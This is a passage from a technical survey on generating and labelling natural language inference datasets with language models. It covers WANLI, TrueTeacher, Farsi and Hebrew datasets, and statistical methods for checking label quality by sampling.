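Suppose the five copies give entailment probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The standard deviation is 0.2, and if neither of the other labels varies more, that is the pair's score. If the copies give 0.97, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99, the score is only about 0.01. The score uses the label that varies most because nobody knows the correct label yet. It is an estimate because the classifier never trained on the new pair. Liu and colleagues tested the estimate on 3,928 MultiNLI pairs and found a correlation of 0.53 with the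 variability measured when those pairs were part of the training data, so the score is a fairly rough guide. They kept the half of the generated pairs with the highest scores, with equal numbers for each intended label.

In the fourth stage, two Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. Each worker could label the pair, revise it and then label it, or discard it. Liu and colleagues dropped a pair if either worker discarded it, which left 107,885 pairs, or 91%. They accepted a revision only when both workers had revised the pair, so revised pairs make up 3.54% of the dataset. They set this rule because workers who edited freely often simplified the examples and brought back the artifacts already known from MultiNLI. The useful revisions were small, such as replacing an unclear "it" with "the power plant".

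When the two workers chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one at random. They did this because two of the researchers had labelled 80 of the disputed pairs themselves and agreed on only 49%, so a third vote would often not have resolved the disagreement. In one disputed pair, the premise is that violent crime has dropped by "almost half" and the hypothesis is that it has not dropped by half. One worker chose entailment and the other contradiction, and both answers are defensible. The third stage probably makes such pairs more common, since a classifier's predictions may be unstable where people disagree. On pairs that neither worker revised, Cohen's kappa was 0.60, somewhat below the 0.70 that Bowman and colleagues reported for SNLI's labellers using a similar statistic.

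### What training on WANLI achieved

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on WANLI, on MultiNLI and on both, then tested it on eight datasets built separately from either. Here are the accuracies on six of them, in percent.

| Test set | What it holds | MultiNLI (393,000 pairs) | Both (496,000) | WANLI (103,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Pairs that share many words, whether or not one follows from the other | 78.1 | 82.0 | 89.3 |
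| Adversarial NLI | Pairs people wrote to fool strong models | 32.4 | 36.8 | 41.1 |
| NLI Diagnostics | Hand-made tests of particular linguistic phenomena | 68.5 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| QNLI | Questions paired with sentences that may answer them | 52.7 | 68.4 | 81.4 |
| FEVER-NLI | Claims paired with Wikipedia text | 68.3 | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Natural Questions NLI | Answers to real questions, restated as claims | 62.3 | 63.2 | 64.2 |

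WANLI beat MultiNLI on all eight tests with about a quarter of the data. It also beat the two datasets combined on seven of them, so adding MultiNLI's easier pairs mostly did harm. The size of the gains varies a lot. On Adversarial NLI, the MultiNLI classifier scores no better than guessing among three labels, and the WANLI classifier's 41.1% is still poor. The gains on QNLI and BIG-Bench (not shown in the table) are also less certain. In an appendix that repeats the comparison, the WANLI classifier scores 76.8% on QNLI instead of 81.4%, and 75.4% on BIG-Bench instead of 85.2%, though both figures are still far above MultiNLI's.

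Training on less data did not help by itself, and choosing ambiguous pairs from MultiNLI did not help much. A model trained on a random MultiNLI subset of WANLI's size scored 71.2% on HANS. One trained on the same number of the most ambiguous MultiNLI pairs scored 74.9% on HANS and 32.7% on Adversarial NLI. The gain must come from WANLI's new text, its new labels or both. Liu and colleagues did not separate these, because each variant would have required another large round of human labelling. The results carried over to T5-base, which was not used to choose the pairs, and its score on HANS rose from 76.4% to 86.3%.

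The WANLI classifier scored 80.2% on the MultiNLI development set, compared with 90.3% for the classifier trained on MultiNLI. Training on both datasets raised the score to 89.9% but kept only about a third of the gain on HANS. Mixing the two is therefore better for text like MultiNLI's, while WANLI alone is probably better for unfamiliar text.

GPT-3 replaced the writers in this design but not the readers. Two people still had to read every pair, which comes to 237,448 readings.

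### A second model as the labeller

A stronger language model can do that reading instead. In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) had FLAN-PaLM 540B label the summaries in the dataset that beat GNLI for checking consistency. Earlier researchers had made false summaries by altering true ones, for instance by swapping names. Such edits can leave a summary true, and they rarely resemble the mistakes a summarization model makes. Gekhman and colleagues collected real mistakes by running five T5 summarizers of different sizes on the same articles. FLAN-PaLM labelled 14% of the largest model's summaries inconsistent, compared with 68% of the smallest's. Dataset builders can therefore adjust the share of negative examples by choosing weaker or stronger summarizers.

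Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came from better text or better labels, which Liu and colleagues could not afford to do. Their baseline was Falsesum, an older dataset of altered human summaries. They combined 100,000 examples of each kind with ANLI, trained the same 11-billion-parameter T5 on each mixture, and measured the area under the ROC curve on summary-checking tests.

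| Summaries | Labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Altered human summaries | Falsesum's own | 80.8 |
| Altered human summaries | FLAN-PaLM's | 85.3 |
| Real model summaries | FLAN-PaLM's, some flipped to match Falsesum's error rate | 85.5 |
| Real model summaries | FLAN-PaLM's | 86.4 |

Better labels alone or more realistic text alone brought most of the gain. This suggests that a dataset builder with a strong labeller can get useful data from mediocre text, and that realistic text makes up for a fair number of wrong labels. The evidence comes from one kind of task with two labels, so it may not fully apply to three-label NLI. Gekhman and colleagues also had FLAN-PaLM check its own labels and filtered the data accordingly. The remaining labels were more accurate, but training on them did not produce a better classifier.

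*SynthLLM* (Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana, 2026) extended the method to three-label NLI in Farsi. More than 110 million people speak Farsi, but its largest human-made NLI dataset has about 10,000 examples. The premises are news passages from the BBC's Farsi service. An mT5-base model trained to summarize Farsi wrote one summary of each passage to serve as the hypothesis. A correct summary is an entailment, while one with an invented or garbled detail is neutral or a contradiction. Panahi and colleagues therefore avoided the best summarizer available, which would have made too few mistakes, and very weak ones, whose output would have been too incoherent to label.

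The summaries had to be cleaned first, because more than 90% of them opened by crediting a news agency, even where the passage mentioned none. The summarizer had learned this pattern from news text. Without the cleaning, nearly every hypothesis would have contained an invented detail.

Three models then labelled the pairs separately: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the open-weight multilingual model Aya-23-35B, and a much smaller DeBERTa classifier trained for NLI. On 750 pairs that people had written and labelled, their accuracy was 77%, 75% and 74%, but they were often wrong about different pairs. On the generated data, GPT-4o-mini agreed with Aya on 62% of pairs and with DeBERTa on 55%.

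An agreement of 62% is about what two such labellers would reach if their mistakes were independent. Both would be right on 0.77 × 0.75, or about 58%, of the pairs, and they would make the same mistake on roughly another 3%, for a total of 61%. The label they agree on would then be right about 95% of the time, so keeping only the agreed pairs would be a simple way to clean the data. But language models tend to share mistakes, so the agreed labels are probably right less often than that. Panahi and colleagues did not try this filter, and the TrueTeacher result suggests that cleaner labels may not improve the classifier much.

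Two human annotators also labelled 600 of the generated pairs, and GPT-4o-mini's labels matched theirs on 72.6%. Some of the model's mistakes came from assuming details that the premise left out. In one pair, the premise is that officials of an unnamed city expect railway services to resume on Wednesday, and the hypothesis is that Isfahan's services will resume. GPT-4o-mini labelled this an entailment, while the annotators labelled it neutral. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the annotators were told to use only the text, while the model's prompt neither included this instruction nor defined the three labels. Agreement was 78.9% on fluent pairs and 62.1% on the rest.

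The labels were also unbalanced. GPT-4o-mini labelled 65,492 pairs as entailment, 32,865 as neutral and 18,331 as contradiction, because summarizers are more often accurate than inaccurate. Panahi and colleagues discarded pairs at random until each label had 16,665. Aya's labels for these same pairs were still unbalanced, with 25,799 entailments and only 7,997 contradictions.

When the summarizer contradicts its source by mistake, its sentences also tend to be less fluent. In an automatic check, 71% of entailment hypotheses passed as fluent Farsi, compared with 53% of contradictions. A classifier could therefore learn to treat awkward sentences as a sign of contradiction. Removing every awkward sentence would fix this, but it would make contradictions even scarcer.

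Panahi and colleagues tested the data by training small mT5 classifiers and scoring them on 1,668 human-labelled test pairs. The results for mT5-base are averages over five runs.

| Training data | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 750 human-made pairs only | 0.38 |
| 50,000 generated pairs only | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed together | 0.55 |
| Human-made first, then generated | 0.56 |
| Generated first, then human-made | 0.61 |

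The rise from 0.38 to 0.61 is large, partly because the starting point is so low. The classifier had learned almost nothing from 750 pairs, since always answering "entailment" would score 0.36 on this test set. The order of training matters. Training on the generated data first lets the classifier learn the general task from many noisy examples, then correct its errors using a few clean ones. With this order, the choice among the three labellers made little difference. Most of the improvement came from the first 10,000 generated pairs, and gains beyond 20,000 were small.

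GPT-4o-mini, with no training on the task, scored 0.75 on the same test set. Someone who can afford to run it on every input doesn't need the small classifier. The generated data are useful, as GNLI's were, when the finished system has to be small or cheap to run.

### Labels that already exist

Sometimes a label is already present in text or data that people made for another reason. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (2025) takes neighbouring sentences from scientific papers where the second begins with a phrase such as "Therefore" or "As a result". The phrase shows how the sentences are related, so the builders delete it and use the relation as the label. Their labels differ from the usual three and include reasoning and contrast. When people labelled 3,253 of these pairs, the human label matched the automatic one on 2,791, or 86%. Neither people nor a model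 had to write new sentences for the dataset. The method is limited to relations that authors mark with a phrase. Neutral pairs have no such phrase, and their labels matched least often.

Dataset builders can also have a model rewrite labelled examples and carry the old label over to the new versions. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) does this for pairs in which the inference depends on Japanese particles similar to "only" or "even". A small change of wording can alter the inference in such sentences, so the inherited label needs checking. For each of 1,041 original pairs, three native speakers labelled two of the model's rewritings. If their majority label matched the inherited one for both, the builders kept all the rewritings of that pair. If it matched for only one, they inspected the rewritings by hand, and if it matched for neither, they discarded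 the pair and all its rewritings.

HEntailment, Keinan and Tsarfaty's native Hebrew dataset, derives its entailments from existing labels in two question-answering datasets, two summarization datasets and one paraphrase dataset. When a question and its correct answer are restated as a sentence, that sentence follows from the passage that answers the question. A human-written summary follows from its article, and two paraphrases follow from each other. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite restated each question and answer, but the judgment that the resulting sentence is true came from the people who annotated the original data.

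Those sources contain no contradictory or neutral pairs, so Keinan and Tsarfaty had to make them. Two thirds of the rule-based edits that produce the contradictions swap one person, organization or place for another, and 16% change a number. Keinan and Tsarfaty left out six other rules, including negating the verb, because the label could be predicted from the edited word alone.

The judge that filtered the edits, the open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, had a narrower and probably easier task than choosing among three labels. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) found a similar difference when marking names in Luxembourgish text. Models judged existing labels about as consistently as people do, but even GPT-5 was inconsistent when producing labels itself.

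The filter still lets through some doubtful pairs. In one example, the premise is that prices rose sharply and inflation reached 66% in 1952. A rule changes the year in the entailment, which gives "The inflation rate in Israel in 1949 was 66%". The dataset labels this a contradiction, although the premise gives no figure for 1949 and a strict reader could call it neutral. In other cases, which make up 5.5% to 27.2% of the contradictions depending on the source, the edited detail does not appear in the premise. The dataset flags these so that users can remove them. Two Hebrew speakers who checked a sample accepted the contradiction label least often.

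Keinan and Tsarfaty take the neutral hypotheses from other documents, choosing among the sentences most similar to the premise to reduce the risk that a change of topic reveals the label. They measure similarity as the cosine between the two texts' vectors from a Hebrew language model, where the maximum is 1. They exclude anything above 0.7, since a very similar sentence might follow from the premise.

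### Native and translated data in Hebrew

Keinan and Tsarfaty did this because they distrust translated datasets. Translated text is simpler and more literal than text originally written in the language, and it stays closer to the source's structure. A single Hebrew word often expresses what takes several words in English, and the usual spelling omits most vowels, which leaves many words ambiguous. Translations from English contain less of this difficulty, so they are a weaker test of whether a model can handle it. They also keep the original's cultural setting. The problem gets worse when researchers both train and test a model on translated data, because a high score could then reflect familiarity with translations rather than skill in Hebrew.

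To see whether translated and native data are interchangeable, Keinan and Tsarfaty fine-tuned models on one and tested them on the other. Their translated sets were HebNLI, made from MultiNLI, and LCHAIM, made from an English dataset with long premises. Scores are macro-F1, a measure of accuracy averaged over the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over six generative language models, scores on HebNLI changed as follows after training on each native source.

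| Native source | Kind of data | Change on HebNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew-Paraphrase | Paraphrases | +0.075 |
| HeQ | Question answering | +0.071 |
| QASem | Question answering | +0.061 |
| HebSummaries | Summaries | −0.023 |
| HeSum | Summaries | −0.108 |
| All five pooled | | +0.011 |

Only HeQ helped on LCHAIM, raising the score by 0.012. Training on HebNLI itself raised the HebNLI score by 0.203, and the best native source gave only about a third of that benefit. Weak models gained most from native data. The smallest, DictaLM 1.7B, started at 0.514 and gained 0.086 on average, while the strongest, Gemma 4 31B, started at 0.863 and lost 0.075.

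In the other direction, training on translated data helped the three weakest models on HEntailment and hurt the three strongest, which had the losses of 0.26 to 0.29 mentioned earlier. Nearly all of the loss came from neutral pairs. The strongest models mislabelled 2% to 3% of these pairs as contradictions before training on HebNLI and 59% to 75% afterwards.

These results support the claim that native and translated data can't stand in for each other, but they are much weaker evidence that translation is the reason. HEntailment differs from HebNLI in how its pairs were produced as well as in its language. In MultiNLI, people wrote each neutral hypothesis for its premise, so a model trained on the translation never sees a neutral sentence taken from a different document. It may have learned that a sentence about something else must be a contradiction, and it could have learned this equally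 well from English. The two translated sets also transferred poorly to each other. Training on HebNLI raised scores on LCHAIM by 0.074, but training on LCHAIM lowered scores on HebNLI by 0.034. Keinan and Tsarfaty did not test the causes separately. Hebrew speakers could write hypotheses from MultiNLI's instructions to do this, which would change the language and keep the method.

HEntailment was most clearly useful as a first stage of training for a small model. Training NeoDictaBERT, a Hebrew classifier, on HEntailment first raised its HebNLI score by 0.21 to 0.31 when the second stage had only 100 to 1,000 HebNLI examples, and by at most 0.03 when it had 5,000 or more. This agrees with the Farsi result, where the generated data also helped most when they came first and the human-made data were scarce. Keinan and Tsarfaty tested two large generative models in the same way and found no consistent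 gain.

### Choosing a design

| Design | Who sets the label | What people still do | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes for a given label (SNLI's prompt) | The instruction | Check a sample | The hypothesis doesn't fit the instruction |
| Model writes for a given label, people correct it (TrMNLI) | The instruction, unless an annotator changes it | Read the pairs and fix labels | Tired or hurried readers accept the proposed label |
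| Model writes pairs, people label them (WANLI) | Two crowd workers | Read every pair twice | Too few contradictions, and many disputed pairs |
| Weak model writes, strong model labels (SynthLLM) | The second model | Check a sample | Too many entailments, and mistakes the labeller makes repeatedly |
| Existing annotations converted to NLI (HEntailment) | Earlier annotators for entailments, rules and similarity for the rest | Write the rules and check a sample | Contradictions and neutral pairs of only a few kinds |

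The second design is a compromise. For the Turkish dataset in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, native speakers corrected wrong labels on the model's hypotheses and removed unnatural Turkish sentences. They could fix typos but not change the content, which limits the artifacts people can reintroduce, as in WANLI. The builder keeps control of the label balance, and a second annotator read only a subset of the pairs. The failure listed for this design can occur whenever people are shown a proposed answer, and the Turkish project did not report measuring it.

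Labelling afterwards made most sense when generators often produced pairs that didn't match the intended label. That is less of a problem with the models of 2025 and 2026, so the main argument for WANLI's approach is now its selection of difficult pairs, which does not depend on GPT-3. A builder could prompt a newer model for pairs with a specific label, use estimated max variability to pick those that are hard for a classifier, and spend the human readers' time on them. Labelling afterwards remains the better choice when the generator is weak in the language, or when the classifier has to recognize the mistakes that models actually make.

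## Checking the labels by sampling

Reading every generated pair, as WANLI's crowd workers did, loses much of the time a model saves. Most builders read a few hundred pairs and use the result to decide whether to trust the rest. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, report that annotation projects usually choose the sample size without a statistical reason and often make it too small.

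A sound check starts with a random sample of pairs from each label. At least two people label the sampled pairs without knowing the intended labels, and the dataset's builder computes how often they agree with the dataset and with each other. The builder decides whether to accept, repair or discard the data only after seeing these results.

### Drawing the sample and hiding the label

A plain random sample works badly when one label is rare. Contradictions make up 17.6% of HEntailment, so 300 pairs drawn at random would include only about 53. A stratified sample avoids this by taking a fixed number at random from each group. Keinan and Tsarfaty stratified by label and source dataset, drawing 21 test pairs for each of the 15 combinations, or 315 in total.

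A sample with equal numbers of each label shows how often annotators agree with each one, but its plain average does not represent the whole dataset. Keinan and Tsarfaty's first annotator agreed with 82.9% of the labels in the sample. Weighting each label by its share of the test set raises the figure to about 86%, because this annotator objected mostly to contradictions, which make up only 21% of the test pairs. Dataset builders should report agreement for each label first, then weight by label share in any overall figure.

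The next step is to hide the intended label, and deleting the label column is not enough. If the file always lists the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses in the same order, the order reveals the label. Showing all three hypotheses for a premise together has a similar effect, even after shuffling, because a checker who recognizes the entailment and the contradiction can mark the third sentence neutral without judging it. Sampling one pair per premise solves this and simplifies the statistics.

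The checkers need a written rule for recurring cases. Keinan and Tsarfaty told their checkers to judge from the premise alone and to treat a plausible but unstated detail as neutral. A pronoun in the hypothesis refers to someone in the premise, following the SNLI convention that both sentences describe the same situation. If the pronoun could refer to several people, the pair is neutral.

They also offered a fourth answer, "incoherent", for a hypothesis too badly written to judge. Without it, a checker has to give a broken sentence one of the three labels, and most would probably choose neutral. The two annotators used it for 11 and 4 of the 315 hypotheses. Keinan and Tsarfaty left those pairs out of the agreement figures, which is reasonable for measuring labels but makes the dataset look better. Counting them as failures lowers the first annotator's agreement with the dataset from 82.9%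 to 80.0% and the second's from 89.1% to 87.9%.

### What 100 pairs per label can show

Proebsting and Poliak checked their data by sampling 100 premises and reading the 300 pairs that each model had written for them, along with SNLI's own pairs. The table gives the percentage of labels they agreed with.

| Writer | All 300 pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.3 | 84 | 99 | 100 |
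| SNLI's crowd workers | 92.7 | 87 | 95 | 96 |
| Llama-2 70b | 89.7 | 73 | 98 | 98 |
| Mistral 7b | 83.7 | 70 | 91 | 90 |
| PaLM 2 | 77.0 | 62 | 90 | 79 |

Every writer did worst on entailments. This is the most important result, and the overall figures don't show it. GPT-4 beat the crowd overall but wrote slightly worse entailments.

Each figure is an estimate from a sample, and the Wilson interval shows how far off it could be. If *p* is the share of labels the checkers accept among *n* pairs, the interval runs between the two values of

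(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For GPT-4's entailments, *p* is 0.84 and *n* is 100. The term z²/2n is about 0.019, the part after the ± sign comes to 0.074, and the divisor is 1.038. The interval is therefore (0.859 ± 0.074) / 1.038, or roughly 76% to 90%. Proebsting and Poliak generated 44,543 training entailments with GPT-4, so somewhere between about 4,500 and 10,900 of them probably have labels the two researchers would reject.

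Klie and colleagues strongly advise against the more familiar textbook formula, the Wald interval, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), because it fails when the error rate is near zero, as it should be in a good dataset. All 100 sampled labels for GPT-4's contradictions were right, so the Wald interval has zero width, which would suggest that the other 44,443 are certainly right too. But if 3% of all the contradictions were wrong, a sample of 100 would still contain no errors about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The Wilson interval extends to an error rate slightly above 3%. Klie and colleagues recommend an exact interval, which is calculated directly from the probability distribution of the number of errors. It is a little wider than Wilson's, at about 75% to 91% for GPT-4's entailments, and most statistics packages will compute it.

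These intervals weaken some of the comparisons in the table. SNLI's entailments have an interval of 79% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with GPT-4's, so the check doesn't show which entailments were better. Llama-2's interval is 64% to 81% and Mistral's is 60% to 78%, so both were very likely worse than SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak dropped PaLM 2 because they agreed with less than 80% of its labels, but its overall interval runs from 72% to 81%. The decision was sensible, though another sample of the same size could have put PaLM 2 just above 80%.

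### How many pairs to check

A builder can work backwards from the precision wanted. For a margin of error *m*, the number of pairs needed is approximately

n = z²·p(1 − p) / m²

where *p* is a guess at the agreement rate. For a guess of 90% and a margin of 3 points, this is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 pairs. That is the number for one label, so a builder who wants this precision for all three has to check about 1,150 pairs.

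| Expected agreement | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 3 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 683 | 1,537 |
| 90% | 138 | 384 | 864 |
| 95% | 73 | 203 | 456 |

The guess at label accuracy should be pessimistic, because a builder who expects 95% and finds 80% will end up with a wider margin of error than planned. A pilot of 50 pairs per label, read before the main check, gives a reasonable guess and also exposes unclear instructions. It makes sense to check more pairs from the label with the most errors, which is entailment for models writing to SNLI's instructions.

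The formula assumes that the dataset is much larger than the sample. A small test set needs fewer checked pairs because the sample covers a good part of it. If *N* pairs have a given label, the builder needs to check n / (1 + (n − 1)/N) of them, where n is the original formula's result. For a test set with 1,000 entailments, the required sample falls from 384 to 278.

### Why three pairs from one premise count as fewer

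These formulas also assume that each pair is drawn independently, but Proebsting and Poliak's 300 pairs come from 100 premises, with three pairs per premise. A vague caption can make all three hypotheses hard to judge, and the model wrote all three in one call, so a misreading of the caption can affect more than one. A checker who reads them together may also interpret the premise in the same odd way each time.

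Statisticians describe the loss with a design effect. If each premise supplies *k* pairs and the errors within a premise have correlation *r*, then the sample is worth

n / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent pairs. With a correlation of 0.2, 300 pairs from 100 premises are worth about 214. With 0.5, they are worth 150. Proebsting and Poliak did not report how errors clustered, so the overall intervals above are probably somewhat too narrow. Their figures for each label don't have this problem, since each premise supplies only one entailment, one neutral pair and one contradiction.

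Klie and colleagues' general rule is to sample at the level where errors are independent. For marking names in text, they recommend drawing whole sentences, because the marks within a sentence depend on each other. For NLI the unit is the premise, or something larger when the generator made several premises from the same material. For example, WANLI requested five pairs from each seed, and the Indonesian COVID-19 dataset has several paraphrases of each fact. Drawing one pair from each group of related pairs keeps the simple formulas valid.

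The Wilson interval estimates how much the result could change if the same people checked a different 100 pairs, but no sampling interval covers the checkers' mistakes. Different people checking the same 100 pairs would also get a different result, and measuring that difference requires a second checker.

### Agreement between the checkers

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement between two checkers, is

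κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the two checkers agree, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. For each label, the share of pairs given that label by one checker is multiplied by the other checker's share, and p_e is the sum of the three products. If both use each label a third of the time, p_e is 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9, or 0.333.

Keinan and Tsarfaty's annotators gave the same label to 256 of the 303 pairs that both could judge, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.845. Chance agreement was about 0.346, and kappa is (0.845 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) = 0.763. With the same observed agreement, kappa would be lower in an unbalanced sample. If both annotators had marked 80% of pairs neutral and 10% with each of the other two labels, chance agreement would be 0.66 and kappa 0.54. Kappas from a stratified sample are therefore not directly comparable with kappas from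 a sample that has the dataset's natural mix of labels.

For GNLI, Hosseini and colleagues held back 500 generated examples, and three of the researchers labelled all of them. Their average kappa was 0.68. At least two of the three agreed on 490 pairs, and all three agreed on 344. The generator's label matched the majority label on 80.4% of the 490 pairs and the unanimous label on 89.5% of the 344.

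The gap between those two figures comes from the pairs on which one person dissented. The percentages imply that the generator's label matched the majority on about 394 of the 490 pairs, including 308 of the unanimous ones. It therefore matched on about 86 of the 146 disputed pairs, or 59%. In one disputed pair, someone promises to post a video of the solution once their phone finishes resetting, and the hypothesis is "I've already solved the problem". One researcher chose entailment and two chose neutral, since the reset might not work. On pairs like this, a mismatch with the majority is weak evidence that the generator made a mistake.

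Quoting only the 89.5% would be misleading because it leaves out nearly a third of the data, and the omitted pairs are the hard ones. A better estimate of how often a careful majority would agree with GNLI's labels is 80.4%, or 78.8% if the 10 pairs without a majority count as disagreements. Both figures are below the 85.8% for individual checkers in SNLI, so GNLI's labels seem somewhat less reliable, though its longer premises and wider range of texts may also make the pairs harder to judge.

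HEntailment did better overall, but its results were uneven. Its annotators scored 0.82 and 0.89 in macro-F1 against the dataset's labels. Keinan and Tsarfaty also gave the same 315 pairs to two commercial models. The table shows the percentage of labels that each person or model agreed with.

| Label in the dataset | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
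| Entailment | 87.5 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 95.2 |
| Neutral | 96.2 | 94.3 | 95.2 | 80.0 |
| Contradiction | 63.2 | 81.2 | 56.0 | 45.7 |

The weak label here is contradiction, where rules produced the examples by editing entailments. The two native speakers also differed by 18 points, a large gap given that they worked from the same guidelines. Reporting only their average would have hidden this gap, and with a single annotator the contradictions might have looked either acceptable or poor.

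### Who should do the checking

Researchers who built a dataset are the easiest checkers to find, and they understand the labels. Proebsting and Poliak checked their own data, as did Hosseini and colleagues. But such checkers know what the generator was supposed to write and have an interest in the result. Proebsting and Poliak report no kappa and don't describe hiding the labels, so readers can't tell how much their expectations influenced the figures. They did apply the same check to SNLI, so their comparison of generated and crowd-written examples is more trustworthy than any of the percentages alone, provided they were equally generous to both.

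Crowd workers have no stake in the result, but some guess, as they did early in SNLI's relabelling. Now that some workers paste tasks into chatbots, dataset builders have to confirm that a person read the sentences. For any language other than English, the checkers should be native speakers, because what a sentence leaves open often depends on one particle or verb form. Keinan and Tsarfaty paid two students, both native Hebrew speakers, who worked separately and returned their files before comparing answers.

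Checkers who see the intended label decide whether to object to it instead of choosing a label themselves. Objecting takes more effort than accepting, and the proposed label is usually defensible on a borderline pair, so they will tend to let it stand. This should raise agreement most on borderline pairs, where the check is most needed. None of the NLI projects discussed here measured the effect by giving the same pairs to one group with labels and another without. A dataset builder with four checkers could do this with 200 pairs. Until someone does, an agreement figure from checkers who saw the labels is best read as an upper limit.

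Instructions can also bias a blind check. Keinan and Tsarfaty told their annotators to accept a contradiction when the hypothesis reverses a fact in the premise, even if only one word differs. This rule is standard in NLI, but they acknowledge that single-word edits are common among their contradictions, so it inclined the annotators to accept them. Contradictions still had the lowest agreement despite this bias, which makes their weakness more believable.

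### Accepting, repairing or discarding

Dataset builders should decide how many errors they will accept in a sample before reading any pairs. Klie and colleagues borrow a method for this from factory inspection, called acceptance sampling. The inspector checks a sample and accepts the batch if the number of errors is within the limit. This usually takes fewer checks than calculating a confidence interval because the inspector only has to decide whether to accept the batch, not estimate its error rate.

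One possible rule is to accept a label if at most 10 of 100 checked pairs are wrong. A label with a true error rate of 5% then passes 99% of the time, one with a rate of 10% passes 58% of the time, and one with a rate of 15% passes 10% of the time. Under this rule, GPT-4's neutral pairs and contradictions pass, but its entailments fail with 16 errors, and SNLI's entailments fail with 13. A dataset builder who would accept SNLI's quality therefore needs a looser rule for entailments and should disclose it.

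Checking one pair at a time and stopping when the result is clear saves even more reading. Klie and colleagues simulated this on CoNLL 2003, a dataset for finding names in text, in which 6.4% of sentences contain an error. They set 2% as an acceptable error rate and 5% as an unacceptable one. Reaching a decision took 278 sentences with a fixed sample and 98 on average with early stopping. A confidence interval with a margin of 2 percentage points needed at least 288. Early stopping saves less when the true error rate falls between the two limits, because a decision then takes more sentences.

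Correcting the sampled pairs does almost nothing for the rest of a large dataset. If a check finds 16 bad entailments in 100, the builder can fix those and still have thousands of wrong labels left. If a label fails the check, the builder can change the prompt and generate that label's pairs again, have people relabel the whole group, or drop the generator, as Proebsting and Poliak dropped PaLM 2. Relabelling everything is practical for a small test set. For SEA-NLI, native speakers read the items and changed 8.89% of the labels. After any repair the builder should draw a fresh sample, because a prompt revised to fix particular pairs will do well on those pairs.

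The error rate at which labels are worth repairing depends on how the data will be used. The TrueTeacher experiments suggest that a fair number of errors is acceptable in training data, but far fewer are acceptable in a test set, where each wrong label marks a correct answer as a mistake.

### A second model as a checker

A language model can read every pair in a large dataset, which people can't do. After Gemma 4 31B had filtered HEntailment's contradictions, Keinan and Tsarfaty had Qwen3.6-27B, a model from a different developer, label all 12,613 test pairs. Its labels matched the dataset's on 11,071 of them, or 87.8%.

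The breakdown by label and source is more useful than the total. Qwen confirmed 91% of entailments, 86% of contradictions and 85% of neutral pairs. But it confirmed only 51% of the neutral pairs built from one of the summary datasets and labeled the rest contradictions. It also rejected 30% of the entailments from one question-answering source, mostly labeling them neutral. The human sample had only 21 pairs from each of these groups, too few to measure a problem precisely. Running a judge model over the whole dataset can show which groups people should check.

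A checker from another developer is less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes, but it still can. Models learn from much of the same text, and Qwen also worked from the same prompt as Gemma. If that prompt described contradiction badly, both models would apply the bad description.

The contradictions show why a model's approval cannot replace people's. On a separate sample of 2,000 contradictions, Qwen agreed with 89% of the labels. The two Hebrew speakers agreed with 63% and 81%, Gemini with 56% and GPT-5.4 mini with 46%. Part of the spread may reflect the samples, since the people and the two commercial models checked only 105 contradictions, drawn evenly from the sources. The spread is still far too wide for one model's agreement to mean much on its own. If Keinan and Tsarfaty had relied only on Qwen, they would have missed the dataset's weakest point, and if they had relied only on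 GPT-5.4 mini, they might have discarded about half of the contradictions.

Using a model to filter a test set also favours that model. Keinan and Tsarfaty rescored their models on only the pairs Qwen had confirmed. Average macro-F1 over all models and training conditions rose by 0.014, while Qwen's own score without fine-tuning rose by 0.050. They rightly use the confirmed subset only as a cross-check on the full test set.

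If people read the pairs the judge disputes, they should also keep a separate random sample. Klie and colleagues warn that pairs picked by an automatic error detector give a biased estimate of the error rate. Reading only disputed pairs makes the dataset look worse than it is and misses errors that the judge accepted.

### Combining a small human sample with many model labels

A human sample gives an estimate that is right on average but imprecise, while a judge model gives a precise estimate that may be wrong. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) illustrates the choice with an example of 100 human labels and 5,000 model labels. Prediction-powered inference combines the two by using the model's labels on a large set of pairs and correcting for its average error on the pairs that people also labelled.

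In the form given in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is

λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the large set) + (people's acceptance rate − λ × judge's acceptance rate, both on the human sample)

The weight λ sets how much to rely on the judge. When λ is zero, the formula uses only the human sample. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average even if the judge is biased, because the bias enters the formula twice and cancels out. This holds only if the human sample is a random draw from the same data.

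Suppose a builder wants to know what share of entailment labels is correct. People read 300 random pairs and accept 252, or 84%. The judge accepts 264 of the same 300, or 88%, and 90% of another 40,000 pairs. On its own, the judge's 90% would have a margin of error of only 0.3 points but would be about 4 points too high. With λ set to 1, the combined estimate is 90 + (84 − 88) = 86%.

Whether this is more precise than the 300 human labels alone depends on how often the judge and the people agree pair by pair. If the judge accepts 24 pairs that the people reject and rejects 12 that they accept, the margin of error is 3.9 points, against 4.1 for the human labels alone, so the 40,000 model labels add almost no precision. A smaller weight works better, and the best value here, about 0.58, gives an estimate of 85.2% with a margin of 3.6 points. A builder would need about 405 human labels to reach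 that precision without the judge.

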